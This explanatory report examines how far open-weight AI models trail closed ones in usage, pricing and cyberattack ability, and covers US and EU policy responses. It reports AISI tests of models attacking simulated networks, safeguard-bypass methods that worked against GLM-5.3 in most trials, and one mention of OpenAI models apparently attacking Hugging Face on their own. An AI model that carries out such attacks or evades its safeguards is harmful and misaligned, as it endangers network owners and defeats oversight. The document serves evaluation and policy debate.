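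A new open-weight model that matched the best closed ones on private benchmarks within two months, despite American export controls, would be evidence that the lag is shrinking. The evidence would be stronger if the developer had trained the model entirely on Chinese chips, because the controls could then do much less to slow its successors.

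## Do people and companies switch once an open model is good enough?

On services that make it easy to change models, developers now send most of their tokens to open-weight models but still spend most of their money on closed ones. One such service, OpenRouter, gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single account. According to its *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 78% of tokens there in late November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, while closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

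Customers stay with closed models mainly for long or difficult work, where a small advantage can be worth a much higher price. For routine work, a cheap model is usually good enough, and it is often an open one.

### What the usage figures leave out

No one has data on the whole market. Lambert calls Hugging Face's download counts noisy, but finds that almost every other measure of adoption follows them closely.

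OpenRouter and the similar AI Gateway from Vercel, a web-hosting company, record actual use. But Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* points out that OpenRouter's data covers only requests that pass through its platform. The data leaves out requests sent straight to a model's owner or through a cloud company, which is how most people use closed models. It also leaves out consumer apps such as ChatGPT and models that companies run on their own machines.

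Open-weight use is missing too. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. At that rate, it would process more tokens in a week than OpenRouter did in its busy last week of November.

Open models have a much smaller role in payment records. In September 2026, 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp, an American platform for company spending, used open-source or Chinese models, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. Ramp probably misses companies that run a free model on their own hardware or pay for one as part of a cloud bill. Payment records can also miss open models inside other products. A company that pays for Cursor's Composer 2 is using a tuned version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but its payment goes to Cursor.

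In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. The survey counts people rather than tokens or money, so a developer who tries an open model at weekends counts as much as one whose company depends on it. The 79% is therefore consistent with Ramp's 3.6%.

### Nagle and Yue's study of 2025

In 2025 most OpenRouter users kept paying for closed models even when an open one looked better and cheaper. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) combined the platform's daily token counts and prices from May to September with each model's ratings in LMArena's blind votes and its scores on tests of science, general knowledge and programming.

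| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 79% | 21% |
| Share of spending | 96% | 4% |
| Average price per million tokens, summer 2025 | $1.86 | $0.23 |
| Average score on the science test GPQA, with closed models at 100 | 100 | 90 |

Nagle and Yue attribute most of the price difference to competition. Anyone can host an open-weight model, and 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services offered Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests Anthropic set it.

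A statistical comparison of models from July 2025 also found that open models received 63 to 88% fewer tokens than closed ones with the same price and test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant in some versions of the calculation.

Nagle and Yue then estimated how much users could have saved. For each week from June to August, they looked for closed models that an open one beat on both price and test score. They calculated

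saving = tokens used × (price of the closed model − price of the better open model)

Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00 per million, yet it got far more use.

Replacing every such closed model would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 57 to 80%, with a median of 71%, depending on the test and on how users chose among the better models. Nagle and Yue applied the median to the whole market for access to language models, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025, and got $24.8 billion in missed savings. Using other estimates of the market's size put the missed savings as high as $48 billion. They estimated that people were already saving only $350 million to $1.23 billion by using open models.

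The $24.8 billion figure is too high as a measure of waste. It leaves out the cost of switching, as Eastwood notes in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* Open models also tend to do better on public tests than on private ones, so some of the closed models in the calculation were probably better in practice than the open ones meant to replace them. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that users could have achieved some of the savings by moving to a newer closed model.

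Another weakness is that Nagle and Yue extrapolate to the whole market from OpenRouter, which handled only about 1% of it. They think this makes their estimate cautious, since people who choose OpenRouter are unusually willing to try alternatives. They interpret the missed savings as the value customers place on everything except price and test scores, which is more defensible than calling them waste. Nagle also advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

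### The growth of open models in 2026

Open models gained quickly in the year after the study. The table adds figures from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), its report for the following month, and Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

| Service | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
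| OpenRouter | Late November 2026 | 78% | Just over 25% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel had passed 70% for the first time. A minority of customers probably accounts for much of this volume. Only about one in eight of Vercel's large business customers ran an open-weight model in a live product in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

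In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, measured by tokens, were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla. DeepSeek also overtook Google that month in number of requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

Closed models lost share on OpenRouter, but the number of tokens they processed grew about fifteenfold. The platform processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025, about 3.7 trillion of them on closed models. In the last full week of November 2026 it processed 250 trillion, about 55 trillion of them on closed models. Most of the rise in open models therefore came from new use.

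Much of the new use came from agents, which usually resend the earlier instructions, files and results to the model at each step of a task. The average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for requests from accounts that behaved like people typing. The price per token therefore matters much more for agents.

Timing also supports the idea that people switch when a model becomes good enough. OpenRouter says that in early 2026 only a few developers had models that worked well as agents, and that open-weight models improved at this later in the year. Cloutier and colleagues argue that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its commercial success.

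Cheap closed models were the first to lose share. In July, Vercel found that Google's share of the tokens used by personal assistants fell by more than half in a month, and that most of the share Google lost on its service went to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic received 61% of spending on Vercel with 32% of the tokens, and its customers paid about fourteen times as much per token as users of open models.

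Programmers then began to spend more on open models too. 凤凰网's *美媒：开发者转向中国开放模型，OpenAI和Anthropic面临分流压力* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek took 34% of spending on coding models on OpenRouter in one week of November 2026, up from about 4% a year earlier.

### When a small lead is worth the price

Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. If an agent has to get 100 steps right in a row, it finishes the task 37% of the time with a 99% chance of success at each step, but only 13% of the time with a 98% chance. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the difference is usually smaller, but it still grows with the length of the task.

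The cost of a failure matters as well. A more expensive model is worth buying if

extra price < (difference in failure rate) × (cost of a failure)

In both of the table's invented cases, the better model costs ten times as much. A failed bug fix wastes an hour of a programmer's time, worth $100, while a wrongly sorted email costs ten cents to correct.

| Task and model | Price per task | Failure rate | Average cost, including failures |
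|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug, better model | $5.00 | 20% | $25.00 |
| Fixing a bug, cheaper model | $0.50 | 30% | $30.50 |
| Sorting an email, better model | $0.010 | 1% | $0.011 |
| Sorting an email, cheaper model | $0.001 | 2% | $0.003 |

The better model is cheaper overall for the bug, but for the email it costs almost four times as much, even though it makes half as many mistakes.

Customers also pay for the software around a model. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable to Kimi K3 partly because of Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software with Claude. They also say that GPT-5.2 scored better on tests than Claude Opus 4.5 but did not give users a better experience, because OpenAI's rival program was crude by comparison.

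Companies in regulated industries have further reasons to choose a closed service. Mozilla says such services include as standard an independent security audit, compliance with the American law on medical records, and an option to store none of the customer's data. Nagle (2025) adds in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* that closed-model companies may offer contractual guarantees that open alternatives cannot.

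Switching takes work, because a team may have spent months adjusting its instructions to one model. This can also keep companies on open models. Lambert observes that many companies set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough.

Other reasons for avoiding open models are mistaken. Some organisations Nagle and Yue spoke to believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors. Others feared that a Chinese model could pass their questions to China even when it ran on their own computers. A company that runs the weights itself can keep all its data on its own servers, but if it uses an outside host, it still has to trust that host.

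### Why developers try open models but do not deploy them

Developers in Mozilla's survey brought open models into live products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. They named these obstacles to using open models:

| Obstacle | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or legal compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Difficulty of installing, hosting or scaling | 23% |
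| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Difficulty evaluating or comparing models | 18% |
| Difficulty fine-tuning or customising | 18% |
| Difficulty connecting to existing systems | 18% |
| Poor documentation or learning materials | 17% |
| Model not good enough | 17% |
| No major obstacle | 12% |

Mozilla found that only one developer in six complained about the quality of open models. Cost was the most common complaint, because free weights still need expensive hardware, but developers who had given up on open models named it about as often as those who still used them. Those who had given up were more likely than current users to name the work of running a model. Large companies got closed models into products more often than small ones did, but company size made little difference for open models. Mozilla concludes that the problem is a lack of good tools rather than money.

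That explanation is plausible, though Mozilla campaigns for open AI and has a reason to favor that explanation over the view that the models aren't good enough. A developer can also avoid most of the work by paying a host to run an open model, as OpenRouter's users do. Open models have grown fastest on OpenRouter and similar services.

### Why routine work moves to cheaper models

At the average prices Nagle and Yue found, open models are much cheaper than closed ones for routine work. Summarising 10,000 customer emails a day, at 2,000 tokens each, uses 20 million tokens. That would cost a company $37.20 a day with closed models and $4.60 with open ones, or about $13,600 and $1,700 a year.

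In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian compared using the best models for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and said that cheaper ones can cost up to 50 times less. The strongest open models offer a smaller discount, so the discount is largest on work that needs the least ability. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in September, the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model at 60% of the price, and two points below Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price.

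Companies can also save money without switching to an open model. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by 80%, which made it cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Roytburg that companies were steering employees away from the most expensive models, often towards mid-priced ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. The share of usage on Ramp that went to the most advanced models fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September.

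### Are language models becoming a commodity?

A commodity is a product, such as wheat, that buyers consider much the same whoever sells it. Sellers can then compete only on price, which falls towards the cost of production. If open models turn language models into a commodity, OpenAI and Anthropic will struggle to recover what they spend on training.

Hosting open-weight models is already close to a commodity business, since many companies sell access to identical weights. Prices have also fallen across the market. The average price paid on OpenRouter fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens. 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports the platform's estimate that moves to cheaper open-weight models accounted for 28% of the fall. Reusing text that a model had already processed, which costs much less than processing it again, accounted for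 a larger 33%. Another 16% came from the growing share of input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens.

Closed companies' revenue still grew sharply. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Anthropic added more than $65 billion in yearly revenue between the general release of Claude Code in May 2025 and August 2026. Despite the prediction in the "no moat" memo, many customers still pay, either because the free models are not as good for their work or because they want more than a model.

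Prices are a better test than revenue of whether models are interchangeable, because a company selling a commodity can also grow if customers buy enough of it. Between January and November, the number of paid tokens bought on OpenRouter grew 52-fold, while spending grew 8.4-fold. In September, businesses on Ramp paid an average of 90 cents per million tokens to Anthropic and 48 cents to OpenAI. If their models were interchangeable, Anthropic could not charge almost twice as much. Kharazian concluded that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power", but that this advantage was wearing down. Its average price had dropped by 22% since the start of August, and OpenAI's by 38%.

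The market has therefore split. For routine work, language models are becoming a commodity, and OpenAI has to match Chinese prices. For the hardest work, customers still pay extra for the best model, but only until a cheaper one can do the same job. In Ramp's data, average prices rose when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell back.

Interconnects expects the split to last, with a few closed companies earning high profits, much as in cloud computing. It predicts that open models will create more value in total, but that many companies will share it. That forecast depends on closed companies continuing to find valuable tasks that open models cannot yet do. Chinese models' share of coding spending on OpenRouter rose from 4% to 34% within a year, which shows how quickly closed companies can lose business in one of these tasks.

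## What does a short lag mean for safety and for the law?

A short lag gives customers cheaper models, but it also means a few companies cannot keep a dangerous skill to themselves for long. Hacking is the skill testers have measured most closely, and in 2026 they mostly found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. In December Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was as good at attacking simulated company networks as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June to which Anthropic restricts access.

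The American government considered blocking Chinese open models in the summer of 2026 but dropped the idea for now. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to test them and reduce their risks, even if they publish the weights, but no government can recall copies people have already downloaded.

### Why the lag is time to prepare

The owner of a closed model can watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten its filters or withdraw the model. According to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026), the American government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. In December Anthropic announced it would no longer let any customer use Claude to help break encryption. A company can enforce such restrictions because every request passes through its own systems.

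A developer that publishes weights gives up these options permanently. People can copy the files, remove the safeguards and run the models where nobody is watching. Civitai's ban on deepfakes, for example, did not affect copies of image models that users already had.

The lag gives people some warning. If a closed model can break into a certain kind of network today, a downloadable model will probably be able to do so some months later, and the network's owners have until then to fix it. The length of that warning is the forward-looking lag, but most published figures look backward, so they are only a rough guide to how much warning people will get next time.

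### How far behind are open models at hacking?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, tested two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the first part, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. The second part used simulated company networks. In one, "The Last Ones", an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

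Other testers combined the results of several tests into one score. CAISI (2026), the American counterpart of AISI, did this with hacking tests, and Epoch AI did it with about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. In October, Barry used Epoch AI's index to place GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, AISI tested again with harder networks in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

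| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Not given | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
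| CAISI, combined score | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, exploit index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Not given | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 5 months |

AISI summarized its July results as a lag of four to seven months, but that range describes only the better of the two models it tested. On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks and a model can get stuck through poor planning as well as poor hacking.

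AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and estimated the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

Part of the spread comes from the different choices of tasks. Of AISI's 70 short tasks, 43 need no more than about three years' experience in cybersecurity, and only eight need more than ten. Epoch AI's index depends mostly on writing exploits, where closed models have lately improved most. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

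AISI's July study matched the open models with closed ones from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

Later that month UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the newest closed models and found that it scored much lower. One test measured how far each model got towards a working attack using each of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 24% and the leading American models an average of 76%. K3 never gained full control of the program, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 finished the whole attack in one of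 its ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times.

These figures don't measure the lag in months. In a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, the analyst Chris McGuire said the assessment put K3 about six months behind at hacking, but the institutes' published summary contains no such estimate. The score gap can be large even when the lag is short if the leading models have just improved quickly, as they had that spring.

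AISI's December result suggests that open-weight models had repeated the April jump within about seven months. On a small simulated network called "Doing Life", Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, but they show that open-weight models had reached roughly the level of the best closed models of June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had.

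The tests show that attacks are becoming cheap, but not that a model could break into a well-protected company, because nobody was defending these networks. Martin reports that each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. In July, a full run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude, although repeated runs don't help with a step the model can never complete.

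### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training

A developer can also try to make a model worse at hacking before publishing it. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Removing this material is meant to keep the model from learning the skill, whereas a refusal rule tries to stop it from using a skill it already has.

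Moonshot trained a second version without these cuts for comparison. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

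The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The timing probably limited the effect as well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the cuts could hardly have removed what K3 had already learned.

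Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would raise the limit of hacking ability, and on its own test K3.1 Pro stayed below DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model. But after testing K3.1 Pro on its networks, AISI called it the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, and the model carried out every hacking task without refusing. Whether a release raises the limit therefore depends on the test, and Moonshot chose the test it used. Nobody outside the company has measured the version without the cuts.

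### The arguments for restricting, allowing and preparing

The case for restricting the most capable open releases starts with the fact that a government can't undo a release if the model turns out to be dangerous, whereas delaying a model that turns out to be harmless for six months deprives users of it only for that time. A delay also gives defenders longer to prepare.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Their methods for bypassing its safeguards worked in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked against Claude. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but AISI and CAISI also found that the safeguards of recent Chinese models did little to prevent hacking.

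Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that governments test every developer's models for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and allow only models that pass to be sold or offered in their markets.

The main weakness of such rules is that the best open-weight models are Chinese. Restrictions on American releases would hardly lengthen the lag, and a Chinese model that failed an American test would still be available to criminals. Chinese rules could matter more. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find flaws automatically, according to InternetUA. If those rules covered model weights, they would bind the open-weight developers closest to the frontier.

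People who oppose restrictions on open releases argue that defenders need them too. A hospital can use a downloaded model to check its own software without sending the code to another company, and no supplier can withdraw the model halfway through the work. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open-weight models in July 2026 to fend off an attack by OpenAI models acting on their own. AISI also relies on published weights for some of its safety research.

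They can also argue that a new release adds danger only if it is better at attacking than the models criminals can already download. This is a strong argument for allowing most releases, since few outperform the best existing open models. It is much weaker for a model like K3.1 Pro, which did outperform them on AISI's tests.

A third approach is to assume that dangerous skills will spread and use the months before they do to strengthen defences. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview. Instead of selling the model to everyone, it gave access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived five months later. This approach does not need other countries' agreement, and it works no matter who publishes the next model.

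Finding a flaw early helps only if users install the fix in time. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the period after Mozilla publishes a fix for its Firefox browser but before users receive it. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Faster discovery can therefore create new openings for attackers unless software makers also shorten this period.

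The three approaches can be combined, because a restriction that delays a release gives defenders more time. The right balance between them depends mainly on how much defenders can do in five months. A browser maker can release an update in days, but a hospital or factory may run the same software for years. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the hacking ability of today's closed models to appear in open-weight ones in 2027, according to Martin.

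### The American debate over Chinese models

The Trump administration had discussed restrictions on Chinese open models before Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports four proposals from 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their models without a licence.
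- Security agencies considered an official warning against using the models.
- The White House considered letting American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department drafted rules that would have used its powers over supply chains.

Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, when K3's success revived the idea. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed companies "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

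In the same week as the joint test of K3, the administration accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable's answers. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration defended open models and ordinary distillation but said secret copying on an industrial scale was theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for such copying.

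Officials also discussed banning American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta opposed them, worried that the two companies would lock in their lead. After these objections, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

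The White House's AI framework, finished in early August, left open models out. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release, and that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. Policy on Chinese models remained unsettled. Parekh describes how Washington acted in November against smuggled chips, rented chips and the copying of American models' answers. Those measures may lengthen the lag, but people can still use the Chinese models.

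A ban would have dealt with only some of the officials' concerns. It could have protected American companies from hidden faults in Chinese models. Just Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. But a ban would have done little against hackers, who could keep using the copies they already had.

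### Open models under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has applied since August 2025 to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. These developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 53 exempts open-source developers from the first two duties but not from the other two. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Act does not require the detailed information on training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition does, so more models can qualify. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require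 large users to get separate permission. Kimi K3's licence would not qualify under these guidelines, because big hosting companies need an agreement with Moonshot.

The exemption also does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against attackers, whether or not they publish the weights.

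A common rule of thumb gives the compute for a model's first stage of training:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used at a time × training tokens

Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so K3.1 Pro is probably above the threshold once its post-training is included.

Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek's R1 falls below the threshold and OpenAI's o1 above it, though the two models scored about the same on reasoning tests. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Under the guidelines, people who modify someone else's model normally take on a developer's duties only if their own training uses more than a third of the original model's compute.

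The Act allows the Commission, from August 2026, to fine developers up to 3% of their yearly worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could end access to a closed model within hours. For an open-weight model, it could stop the developer from offering the files in the EU but would not affect copies already on other people's computers.
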